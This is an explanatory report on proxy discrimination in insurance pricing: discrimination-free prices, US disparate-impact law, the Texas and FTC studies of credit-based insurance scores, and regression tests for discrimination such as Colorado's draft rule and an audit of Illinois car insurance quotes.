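The insurer needs only a new driver's mileage to quote the $480 low-mileage price. But to calculate that price, it needs each group's costs at each mileage and each group's share of its customers. It can't work these out without collecting data on the protected trait for past customers, or at least for a good sample of them.

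An insurer without data on the trait also cannot tell from its own files whether its prices involve proxy discrimination. Suppose that groups A and B both cost $440 at low mileage and $920 at high mileage. The insurer would see the same average costs as in the worked example and charge the same prices, but there would be no proxy discrimination. Many European insurers are in this position with sex. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) reports that the EU's ban on using sex has led many of them to stop recording it.

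*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to use data on protected traits in a form that preserves customers' privacy. Another option is to estimate the trait from other information, but this introduces errors, which a later section on testing discusses.

Even complete records may not be enough to calculate a discrimination-free price. The formula requires an estimate of what a person with a given x would cost in each group, and sometimes a group contains no such person. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, education is a rating factor and one of its categories is "girls college degree". No man has one, so the data contain no cost for men in that category. The insurer must then drop the variable, use a coarser one, or assume that men's and women's costs differ there by the same proportion as elsewhere, which it cannot check.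 This problem probably grows as insurers add detail from text and photographs, because the more precisely x describes someone, the more likely it is that nearly everyone who matches it belongs to one group. Cost estimates are also less reliable for small groups, and those errors carry over into the discrimination-free price.

### The actuarial reply

Many actuaries object to the idea that an accurate price needs correcting. Boonen and colleagues describe pricing by risk as the foundation of the business, and say it keeps insurers solvent and has long had the law's approval. By this standard, a premium is fair when it matches the customer's expected cost, so the worked example is unfair to group A. Its members cost $533 on average but pay $600 under the unawareness price and $613 under the discrimination-free price. A low-mileage driver in group A costs $400 and pays $480.

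Overcharging people like this can lead to adverse selection, in which customers who cost less than they pay leave and the insurer keeps the expensive ones. Suppose a rival identifies the 400 low-mileage drivers in group A and offers them cover at $450. If they all leave, the insurer loses $192,000 in premiums but only $160,000 in claims, a shortfall of $32,000, or about $53 for each of the remaining 600 drivers. Raising prices to cover the shortfall would give more customers a reason to leave.

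This argument is stronger in some markets than in others. A rival could make that offer only by using the trait or a proxy for it, so a rule that binds every insurer would largely prevent it. Nearly all US drivers must also buy liability cover, so they can't respond to a high price by going without it. Adverse selection is a more serious threat to life insurance, where people can choose whether to buy and how much, and may know more about their own health than the insurer does.

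Accuracy falls modestly in the example. The typical error, measured as the root mean squared difference between the price and each driver's expected cost, rises from $89 to $98. The unawareness price always has the lower error because it is defined as the most accurate price that can be set using x alone.

Taken to its conclusion, the accuracy argument also supports charging each driver $400, $600, $800 or $1,000 according to group, which a ban on the trait forbids. Anyone who accepts the ban has already accepted some inaccuracy for the sake of another goal. Prince and Schwarcz describe such goals, including sharing risk across society and not discouraging people from taking genetic tests. A person who avoids testing for fear of higher premiums will hardly care whether the insurer used the test result or inferred it from a Facebook group. The case for accuracy is therefore strong for the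 $400 that mileage itself adds to costs, and much weaker for the extra $80. However, the discrimination-free price shifts slightly more of the cost of group B's higher claims to group A.

### Other definitions of a fair price

Fairness research outside insurance often compares outcomes between groups. The best-known standard, demographic parity, requires the groups to pay the same on average. In the worked example, only the flat $680 price meets it. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), by the four researchers who devised the discrimination-free price, examines a case where the permitted information fully describes a customer's risk, so the protected trait adds nothing. Proxy discrimination is impossible there because the left-hand bracket in the formula is zero, yet the natural price failed all three of the most popular group-fairness standards. The researchers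 found this puzzling and asked for comments. The result suggests that group standards measure something other than proxy discrimination, so an insurer that passes one kind of test may fail the other.

Boonen and colleagues compared pricing methods on accuracy and three kinds of fairness, which were fairness between groups, between similar individuals, and between a customer and a hypothetical version of that customer with a different trait. Boosted trees predicted costs better than generalized linear models but widened the disparities. One method did best on group fairness, and a different one did best on the other two kinds. They proposed an algorithm that generates many compromise prices and a procedure for choosing among them, but someone must still decide how much each goal should count.

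*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) lets the insurer use every variable to model losses. It then finds the pricing probabilities closest to the real ones under which a small change in the protected trait does not affect the price. It also requires expected losses, given the permitted information, to match those of the original model, so that no group of customers subsidises another. In the worked example, this requirement seems to leave prices based only on expected cost at $440 and $920. The method would then change only what an insurer adds for risk, such as a margin against unusually large losses. With several protected traits, a solution may not exist, so Miao and Pesenti use a compromise between the solutions for each trait.

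A more basic objection is that customers don't pay the modelled cost. Insurers also set prices by what rivals charge and how likely each customer is to leave. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, cite research showing that these later steps can undo fairness built into the cost model. An insurer could calculate $480 and $880 correctly, then add a larger margin for customers who rarely shop around. If those customers are mostly in group B, the gap widens again. Huang and Hooker therefore examine the prices insurers quote.

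### Disparate impact in US law

Federal law reaches unintended discrimination in insurance mainly through housing. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other traits in selling, renting and financing homes and in other housing-related activities, so it bears on home insurance but not on car or life policies. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule confirming that a practice can violate the Act through its effects alone. Under the rule, a company can defend a practice that harms a protected group by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, but the other side can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. A home insurer would point to accurate pricing as its purpose, and a complainant could offer something like the discrimination-free price as the alternative.

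The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies and another insurance trade group quickly challenged HUD's 2013 disparate-impact rule in court, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). The second group later dropped out. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Inclusive Communities*, a Texas case, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD rewrote its rule in 2020, partly to clarify how it applied alongside state insurance laws. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 rule in 2023.

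The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it US policy to eliminate such liability as far as possible. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its rule and leave the subject to the courts. HUD argued that the rule gave companies little certainty because, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. In *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other civil rights and consumer groups urged HUD to keep the rule. HUD had not made the deletion final when it issued a supplementary notice in August 2026.

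The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act in December 2025, and the Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). HUD's August notice proposes the same for its own Title VI rules. Title VI applies to organisations that receive federal money, so these changes matter less to a typical home insurer than what happens to the Fair Housing Act rule.

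Deleting that rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which interprets the Act itself. HUD says its proposal would not change anyone's rights or obligations. A homeowner could still sue, but judges would have to work out the details without the rule, and the homeowner could expect less help from the government. HUD has also revoked guidance documents it considered inconsistent with the Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Insurers can also invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act, under which a federal law that isn't specifically about insurance generally gives way if it would impair a state's insurance law.

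HUD's August notice also raises a constitutional objection that could affect the remedies described above. HUD argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to consider race to avoid such outcomes, and that the guarantee of equal protection forbids this. The notice concerns recipients of HUD funding, but the objection could also apply to an insurer that wanted to charge a discrimination-free price, because it would have to collect data on race and use them in its calculations. The insurer could answer that no customer's price depends on that customer's own race, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

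Not all states have followed the federal retreat. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (NFHA, 2026). The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, but NFHA's announcement doesn't list insurance as a separate area. The most important rules for car and life insurance come from state insurance regulators. Huang and Hooker note that companies in Colorado and New York must now show that their pricing is not discriminatory.

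## What did the dispute over credit-based insurance scores show?

The dispute showed that a variable can predict claims well and widen price gaps between racial groups even if, on the best available estimate, only a small part of its predictive power comes from standing in for race. American insurers have priced car and home policies partly on credit history since the 1990s. Regulators in Texas and economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer protection agency, tested the practice on individual customers' records. Their studies concern statistical formulas, not language models, but nobody has established why credit history predicts claims, and newer models raise the same problem.

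### How credit history entered pricing

Home insurers had long checked applicants for past bankruptcies. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), Fair Isaac, a company known for the credit scores that lenders use, began selling the first modern insurance score in 1993, for home insurance. It added a car insurance score in 1995. ChoicePoint, a data company, released a rival score at about the same time, and some insurers later built their own.

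To build a score, a developer takes a sample of past policies and looks up each customer's credit record as it stood when the policy period began. The developer then fits a model that uses the record to predict claims during that period. Typical inputs are late payments, the share of a credit limit in use, recent applications for credit, the age of accounts and the types of loan. Insurers use the score to estimate claims, not to predict whether a customer will pay the premium.

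Competition spread the use of credit scores in car insurance. In the early 1990s, the insurer Progressive used better risk prediction to find drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, then offered them lower prices. Many rivals responded by adopting credit scores. By the time of the FTC's report, all fifteen of the largest car insurers, with 72% of the market, used them. Most kept their formulas secret. Insurers told the FTC that in states that required publication, most companies used a different model so that competitors could not copy the one they used elsewhere.

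### Why would a credit report predict a crash?

The FTC collected several possible explanations for the link between credit-based insurance scores and claims. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully and maintain their brakes. Research links attitudes to risk in different parts of life, but the article that applied it to insurance scores combined studies of separate groups of people. Money trouble may also cause stress that makes people drive less attentively. People with low scores may also share a car among more drivers, so that each car covers more miles.

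Another possible explanation is that people short of cash make claims for small damage that others would pay for themselves. That should lower the average claim among customers with low scores. The FTC found that these customers made many more claims, but their average claim was about the same size as other customers', except under comprehensive cover, which includes theft. The link also held for damage to other people's property, where the other driver usually starts the claim. Someone with savings might still settle privately with that driver, so the explanation could account for part of the link.

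The FTC tested only one of these ideas, car maintenance. If neglected repairs explained the link between low scores and higher claims, the link should be weak for new cars. Among the oldest cars, customers with the lowest scores cost 1.81 times as much in property damage claims as those with the highest, and among the newest cars the ratio was still 1.68. Maintenance may therefore matter a little, but it can't be the main cause.

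What an insurer should do depends on why low credit scores predict claims. If the reason is mileage, the insurer could measure mileage and rely less on the credit report. If the reason is carelessness, there may be no better measure to collect. If the reason is that race or income predicts claims, the score is a proxy for race or income.

### Texas tests the scores

In 2003 the Texas legislature ordered a study of insurers' use of credit information, after complaints about it had risen from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002. Six insurance groups had to hand over records on about 2 million policies for the Texas Department of Insurance's report, *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004). The department obtained customers' race from driver records and identified Hispanic customers by surname, whereas earlier studies had mostly inferred race from the make-up of a zip code.

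Black customers' average scores were roughly 10% to 35% worse than white customers', depending on the insurer's model, and Hispanic customers' were 5% to 25% worse. At one car insurer, Black customers made up 13% of drivers whose race was known, but about a third of those in the worst score range and 2% in the best. With everything else held constant, the score changed rates by 11% at one insurer and by 400% at another, though few customers were at the extremes.

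In the second report, which the state's insurance commissioner sent to legislators (Montemayor, 2005), credit still predicted claims once other rating factors were in the model. The 10% of customers with the worst scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claim costs of the 10% with the best. For car liability cover, credit was about as useful as driving record or territory. Only a combined measure of age, sex, marital status and vehicle use was consistently more important.

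Montemayor first suspected that credit merely stood in for an unlawful factor, which would have given him legal grounds for a ban. He concluded that the study did not support this suspicion, because scores improved predictions, were not based on race, and did not reliably indicate a person's race. He argued that uneven effects alone did not justify a ban, because every rating factor is distributed unevenly across groups to some extent, and banning all of them would mean charging everyone the same.

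His conclusion went further than the study supported. The second analysis included territory, age and driving record but not race, even though the department had the data. Credit scores could have improved that model's predictions by acting as a proxy for race, so ruling this out still required adding race to the model.

### The FTC puts race into the model

In 2003, Congress ordered the FTC to study credit-based insurance scores. The agency obtained policies from five car insurers with 27% of the national market, covering July 2000 to June 2001, and matched customers to Social Security records, a list of Hispanic surnames and census data. It had to estimate the effect of scores on predicted claims instead of on prices, because insurers had set many of the premiums in its data without using scores.

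After the FTC allowed for other risk factors, customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers, on average, 1.7 times as much in property damage claims as those in the highest tenth. But even in the lowest tenth, there were only 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars, so most people who paid more because of a low score would have made no claim that year.

The FTC then compared claims predictions made without scores, with scores, and with scores that could not act as proxies for race, ethnicity or neighbourhood income. For the third set, it estimated the effect of scores in a model that included those traits, then predicted claims without using the traits. This resembles the discrimination-free price described in the previous section, applied to one variable.

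| Group | Median customer's place in the score ranking (100 is best) | Change in predicted claims when scores are used | Same change with the proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23 | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanic | 32 | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54 | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asian | 52 | −4.9% | −4.8% |

Proxying therefore accounted for 1.1 points of the 10-point increase for Black customers, or about a ninth, and for a sixth of the increase for Hispanic customers. If a Black customer's predicted claims were $500 without scores, using scores would add $50 on average. Of that, $5.50 would come from proxying, and the other $44.50 would be disparate impact without proxying.

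The size of the proxy effect depended on the type of cover, because the previous section's formula requires both a cost difference between groups and a link between the score and group membership. For property damage cover, Black and Hispanic customers did not cost significantly more than white customers once the FTC allowed for other factors. Asian customers did, but their scores were similar to everyone else's. One of the two conditions therefore failed for each group, and the FTC found no proxy effect. Both conditions held for comprehensive cover. Customers in the lowest tenth of scores looked 1.95 times as costly as those in the highest tenth before the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and income, and 1.74 times as costly afterwards. The FTC distrusted the result for comprehensive cover because it lacked a good measure of local theft risk.

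The FTC also found a proxy effect in its measure of local accident risk. That measure raised Black customers' predicted claims by 5.4%, or by 4.7% with the proxy effect removed, a proportional drop similar to the one for credit scores.

Congress had also asked whether a score with smaller gaps between groups could predict equally well. The FTC built its own score from 15 of 180 credit variables, then rebuilt it using only white customers' data so that it could not gain accuracy by telling racial and ethnic groups apart. The rebuilt score predicted about as well as the original, and the gaps between Black, Hispanic and white customers barely changed. Other attempts to narrow the gaps without losing accuracy also failed, though the FTC cautioned that this did not prove such a score was impossible.

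### Who chose the data

Four of the five commissioners approved the report. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) objected that its central data came from an industry-sponsored study, and only from companies willing to share. The FTC could have compelled insurers to answer under oath, as it had recently done with 99 oil companies for a report on petrol prices. The insurers' records came without company names. They also under-represented minorities and poor people, so staff had to reweight them. Harbour accepted that scores might well predict claims but thought the true proxy effect could be larger than the FTC's estimate.

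In a joint statement quoted in the Honolulu Advertiser, consumer groups compared the report's use of data chosen by insurers to studying the effects of smoking with data selected by tobacco companies. Leibowitz voted to release the report, but in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) he noted that insurers had "elected to submit" the data and said the racial gaps in scores were no cause for celebration.

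Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) replied in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic* that the insurers had given written assurances in March 2007, and that false assurances could help to establish a crime. The companies did not record race, so they could not have arranged the records to produce a particular racial result. Claims data that ChoicePoint had collected from most major insurers showed the same link between scores and claims, as did the Texas study, which used data the state had obtained through its regulatory powers.

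The majority's answer is better supported on prediction than on proxying. ChoicePoint sold the score being tested, but Texas had no such interest and reached the same conclusion about prediction. Texas did not test for proxying, so no second source confirms the estimate that it accounts for one-ninth of the gap. The FTC's race data were also imprecise, and for some customers they were only a probability based on the census block. Errors of this kind usually make a control for race less effective, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Even if the true share were twice as large, most of the gap would still not be due to proxying.

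### Where the gap in scores comes from

The FTC could not explain why the groups' scores differ so much. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income moved the median Black customer only from the 23rd to the 27th percentile. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Understanding Potential Influences of Racial Bias on P&C Insurance* (2022) looks for causes outside insurance. It reviews existing research on four rating factors (credit scores, location, home ownership and driving records) without analysing new claims data.

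The society's discussion of credit starts with banks' long refusal to lend in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, which made it harder for families to build wealth and pay bills on time. It cites a study in which courts issued debt-collection judgments at twice the rate in mostly Black communities as in white ones, even after the researchers accounted for income. About 26 million Americans have no credit history with the bureaus, with higher rates among Black and Hispanic people. Credit files also usually omit rent payments, though including them would help tenants who pay on time. An FTC study found errors in the files of 5% of consumers.

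Location works in a similar way. Smaller areas such as zip codes are more likely than cities or counties to contain mostly people of one race, so pricing by them can be both more accurate and more closely tied to race.

This is consistent with the FTC's finding that the proxy effect is small. A history of discrimination can leave a family with less money and a worse credit file, and credit files can still predict claims just as well among the family's white neighbours. The society did not call any of the four factors inappropriate. It concluded that historical bias does not necessarily undermine the factors' statistical link with losses, and that someone still needs to measure how much it affects what customers pay.

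### What lawmakers objected to

Lawmakers were often troubled more by the reasons for people's low scores than by the statistics. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from the legislative and regulatory debates. The policymakers broadly accepted that prices should follow expected costs, but they kept asking what had caused a low score, which is irrelevant to that principle. They did not want insurers to treat someone who fell into debt after a misfortune like someone who had spent recklessly, and a single score does not distinguish between the two.

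Insurers usually reply that blame has nothing to do with expected cost. Whether that reply holds for a particular driver depends on why low scores predict claims, which has not been explained. If the reason is that money trouble distracts drivers, a widow who fell behind on her bills after a funeral may be a higher risk. If the reason is that careless people neglect their bills, she is a careful driver whom the score has misclassified, even if it is right on average. In that case, the lawmakers' moral complaint is also a complaint about accuracy.

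The public seems to reason as the lawmakers did. In a later national survey, *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat found that Americans draw strong moral distinctions between kinds of personal data even when told that the data predict claims. Texas Appleseed (2026), an advocacy group, described similar views to a Texas Senate hearing in July 2026. Drivers it had consulted overwhelmingly accepted pricing by driving behaviour and objected to the use of credit scores, marital status, gender and zip codes. Some were puzzled that paying for car insurance on time did not improve the credit score used to price it.

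### Limits, exceptions and bans

By June 2006, 48 states had some rule on insurers' use of credit, and most limited the practice rather than banning it. Many copied a model act that the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of state lawmakers, released in 2002. Under the act, an insurer may not refuse or cancel a policy, or raise its price, based on credit alone. The insurer must also file its scoring model with the state and recalculate the price if the credit bureau corrects an error. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on insurers’ practice of credit scoring* lists 28 states that have adopted the act in some form.

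The rule against relying on credit alone is weak because an insurer that also considers driving record and location complies, no matter how heavily it weights the credit score.

NCOIL (2025) keeps the same approach in the July 2025 text of its act. An insurer that can't calculate a score must treat the customer as having neutral credit, as the insurer defines it, leave credit out, or show the regulator that the missing history relates to risk and get approval for its treatment. The act also bars insurers from taking action against a customer based on a credit report or score more than 90 days old. Alabama's rules go further and forbid insurers to calculate a score from missing history, according to an NAIC chart entry dated June 2025.

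Lawmakers also wrote exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, according to a summary of Kiviat's work on The Society Pages, a sociology site. These exceptions follow from the concern about blame, but they help only people who can document a misfortune on the list. They do not cover the slow effects of low wages or past lending discrimination, which do not count as events.

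A few states went further. Hawaii banned credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts did so in effect through their power to approve rates. New Jersey had a similar ban but dropped it. Maryland barred insurers from using credit to price existing customers' car policies, and Oregon barred them from using it to raise existing customers' rates.

In 2021 Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried unsuccessfully to ban credit-based pricing temporarily for some personal policies. The CARES Act, the federal pandemic relief law, required lenders to report many borrowers with payment relief as up to date. Kreidler argued that this had made credit files unreliable and that they would penalise people once the protection ended. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2021), which represents credit bureaus, called this speculation and said the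 files were highly accurate and the law was working as intended. In October 2021 a court struck down his emergency rule because he lacked good cause to bypass the normal rulemaking process. He then adopted a regular rule, which a court overturned in 2022 because state law already allowed insurers to use credit. Montemayor had warned in 2005 that a ban without a change in the statute could lead to years of litigation.

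### What a ban does to prices

There is little direct evidence on prices after a ban, so most estimates work backwards from what happened when insurers adopted scores. The FTC calculated that using scores would lower predicted claims for 59% of customers, by a median of 13%, and raise them for 41%, by a median of 16%. If a ban reversed this, about three in five customers would pay more. Their prices would typically rise by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87), while the other customers' prices would typically fall by about 14% (1 ÷ 1.16). The average price for Black customers would fall by about 9%. These estimates assume that prices follow predicted claims exactly and that insurers find no substitute for credit. If insurers gave more weight to territory, for instance, prices for Black customers would fall by less.

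As insurers in Texas introduced or extended credit scoring, about 90% of car policyholders saw their rates move by up to 40% in either direction, and almost 10% saw larger changes. Montemayor expected an overnight ban to cause similarly abrupt rate changes, with no change in anyone's risk, and advised phasing the ban in.

Insurers also argue that scores let them accept customers they would otherwise refuse. To test this, the FTC looked at the state-run programmes that cover drivers whom private insurers turn away. From 1996 to 2003, these programmes had a larger share of the market in states without credit scoring, but this was already true before scoring began. The share fell and levelled off in almost the same way in both groups of states. These figures show no sign that scoring either harmed or improved the availability of insurance.

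### What carries over to newer models

Ordinary rate law required only that a rating factor predict differences in cost. Credit scores did, so regulators could not forbid them just because they disliked them. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies objected that if insurers did not have to explain why a factor predicted cost, they could price by hair colour. An insurer might answer that hair colour would fail the statistical test, but a model that reads applications or photographs could search thousands of such features, and some would pass by chance or because they track a protected trait. Lawmakers could debate the use of late payments and write an exception for a death in the family because everyone understood what a late payment was, which isn't possible for a pattern in an embedding that nobody can identify.

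The burden of proof fell mostly on the critics. Insurers had to show that the scores were linked to losses, while a regulator who suspected that the scores were a proxy for race had to find the evidence. Huang and Hooker propose a test that reverses this by requiring the company to show that any racial disparity is within a tolerance fixed in advance. If the sample is too small to tell, the result is "insufficient information" instead of a pass. Under such a rule, insurers would have had to fill the gaps in the FTC's data.

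The dispute showed that what anyone could prove depended on access to data. Insurers had the claims, credit vendors had the scores, and government agencies had the records on race. Even the analysis that Milliman (2021), an actuarial firm, submitted for insurers opposing Washington's ban used data from the credit bureau TransUnion and the vendor LexisNexis. Texas could reconstruct what had happened because credit vendors had kept archived files from 2001 and could run the scoring formulas on them again. An insurer that prices with a hosted language model may not be able to do the same, because the supplier can change or withdraw the model. An investigator a few years later could not reconstruct the insurer's decisions unless it had saved the documents, the prompts and the model's outputs.

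## How can a pricing system be tested for discrimination?

An auditor can collect the prices a system has set, find out or estimate each customer's race, and use regression to measure how race and price are related. Regulators tend to favor two tests. The parity test holds legitimate risk factors constant and checks whether groups still pay different prices. The coefficient-shift test adds race to the regression and checks whether the weight on another variable, such as credit history, changes. The evidence on both tests concerns ordinary pricing formulas and comes mainly from a draft rule for life insurers in Colorado and a study of car insurance quotes in Illinois.

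### What each test can find

The parity test's formal name is conditional demographic parity. The auditor fits an equation in which price equals a constant, plus each legitimate factor times its weight, plus a gap for members of the protected group. The insurer passes if the gap is close to zero.

The result depends heavily on which factors the auditor holds constant. The invented car insurer in the section on proxy discrimination prices by mileage alone, so groups A and B pay the same at each mileage. The insurer passes if the auditor considers mileage a legitimate factor and holds it constant. Otherwise it fails, because group B pays $200 more on average. A formula that doesn't use race will always pass if the auditor holds constant everything it does use.

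That insurer therefore passes the parity test even though $80 of its charge for high mileage is a proxy effect. The coefficient-shift test is meant to find such effects. If the auditor's regressions predict claim costs, adding group membership lowers the estimated extra cost of high mileage from $480 to $400, and the $80 difference is the proxy effect. The FTC's study of credit-based insurance scores used similar logic and also relied on claims data.

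The test is weaker when the regressions predict the insurer's prices instead. Mileage alone reproduces both of this insurer's prices exactly, so adding group membership changes nothing and the test misses the proxy effect. A shift appears only when the auditor's equation fails to reproduce the insurer's formula. Colorado's draft and the Illinois study apply the test to prices or approvals.

### Colorado's draft rule, step by step

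The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models built on them, in a way that unfairly discriminates. It defines unfair discrimination as a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group that exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". The law requires the insurance commissioner to write rules on how insurers can show that they have tested for this, but it does not require insurers to ask customers their race.

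The state released a draft for life insurers in late September 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The text, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, sets out these steps:

1. The insurer estimates the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since it began using external data. It uses each person's name and address and four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white.
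2. It tests approvals with a logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It may hold constant only policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants by a statistically significant amount (a p-value below 0.05) and by at least five percentage points, the insurer goes on to step 4.
3. It tests the premium per $1,000 of cover in the same way, with a linear regression. A significant difference of at least 5% of the average premium leads to step 4.
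4. It runs two regressions with all its underwriting variables, one without race and one with it. If the coefficient on any external variable differs between them, the rule treats that variable, and the model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory.
5. It takes immediate steps to fix the problem, tests again, and reports to the state every year.

Steps 2 and 3 are a broad screen because they control for so few variables. Health is not one of them, so if one group has more diagnosed heart disease, a gap may appear that has nothing to do with external data. Step 4 adds medical information but sets no minimum size for a change in a coefficient, so a variable would fail if its coefficient moved from 0.500 to 0.499. Because the regression now includes every variable the insurer used, adding race can change the coefficients only where the regression misses some feature of the insurer's formula.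 Step 4 could therefore fail a harmless variable because the regression fits the formula poorly, or pass a real proxy for race because it fits perfectly.

The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of the test on 17 June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). This version gives insurers more choice of control variables and holds the model's risk score constant. It therefore checks only whether people with the same score get the same treatment, so it can't detect a score that is itself a proxy for race.

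Colorado had adopted neither version when it last reissued its guidance in June 2026. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their testing in that year's report but expected later reports to include it (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the version of 10 June 2026 extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in place until the state adopts testing rules. Under those terms, life insurers did not have to describe any testing in their reports due on 1 December 2026. The state's separate governance rule already requires car and health insurers to remedy discrimination that quantitative testing detects, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes, but no rule yet specifies how to test.

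New York's 2024 guidance also encourages insurers to test for unequal outcomes but lets them choose the method. According to Huang and Hooker, it lists several measures without settling whether to hold risk factors constant.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Colorado's draft names a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. For each group, it multiplies the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group, the share of the group with the person's first name, and the share of the group living in the person's area. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all groups.

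Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black, and that the applicant's first name is equally common in both groups. If Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in the applicant's zip code, the probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 4) ÷ (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80%. If the applicant moved to a zip code where the ratio was reversed, the probability would be 20%, and an insurer that assigns everyone to their most likely group would record the applicant as white.

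*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) checked the method against 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, nearly a third, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

These errors mix the groups together, which shrinks the measured gap. The study matched each voter to the average car insurance quote for that person's zip code, age and sex. When voters were grouped by self-reported race, quotes for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than those for white voters. Mixing alone would reduce that gap to $1.71. If a true premium gap of 7% shrank by the same proportion, it would measure 4.5%, below Colorado's 5% threshold.

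When the researchers ran the regression on inferred race, however, the gap rose to $3.42. The method makes more errors in zip codes where one group predominates, and these errors remained correlated with price after the researchers controlled for local racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment. A likely reason is that the quotes and the inferred label both depend on location, so the label may track the quotes more closely than race does. For life insurers that don't price by address, using inferred race may be more likely to shrink the measured gap than to inflate it, though the study didn't test this.

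The dispute over such estimates began before the insurance rules. Federal regulators used a version based on surname and address in car-loan cases from 2013, beginning with Ally Bank, and Republican congressional staff attacked it as junk science. Xin and colleagues recommend treating the results as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to a British proposal for trusted third parties, which could hold data on race and run the tests without showing it to insurers.

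### Quotes from 34 Illinois insurers

Even with perfect data on race, the auditor has to judge whether a measured gap could be due to chance in which customers were sampled. The auditor does this using the standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary from sample to sample. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that each price includes a random error that is unrelated to the customer's characteristics and equally variable for everyone.

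A conventional pricing formula has no random error, because it returns the same price each time for the same customer. Huang and Hooker point out that whatever the auditor's regression leaves unexplained is part of the insurer's formula, such as a territory charge or a jump between credit tiers. The unexplained amounts are often larger for some kinds of customers than others, so the usual standard error can be too large or too small. Huang and Hooker recommend the sandwich estimator, which uses each observation's own unexplained amount instead of one average for all.

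They tried both methods on 2017 quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. Every quote was for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry, so only the insurer and the zip code varied. In 104 of the 923 zip codes, at least half the residents were not white. The average premium was 35% higher in those zip codes than elsewhere ($482 compared with $356), while average claim costs were only 12% higher.

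The parity test controlled for the state's figure for average claim costs in each zip code and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers failed. Drivers in minority zip codes paid between $34 and $158 more a year than drivers in white zip codes with comparable risk. The sandwich standard errors were 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, but the gaps were statistically significant with either.

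The correction mattered much more for the coefficient-shift test, in which the researchers checked whether the coefficient on average claim costs changed when they added the minority indicator. Standard practice adds the variances of the two estimates, as if they came from separate samples. But both regressions use the same prices, so a sample that raises one estimate usually raises the other, and the difference between them varies much less than either one. Correcting for this made the standard error of the difference 92% smaller on average.

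At Farmers Automobile, for example, the weight on claim costs shifted by 22.2%. That is 1.07 standard errors under the usual formula, which is not significant, and 12.59 under the corrected one, which is. The shift was significant at none of the 34 insurers under the usual formula and at all 34 under the corrected one. At 16 of them it exceeded 10%, a threshold the researchers chose themselves.

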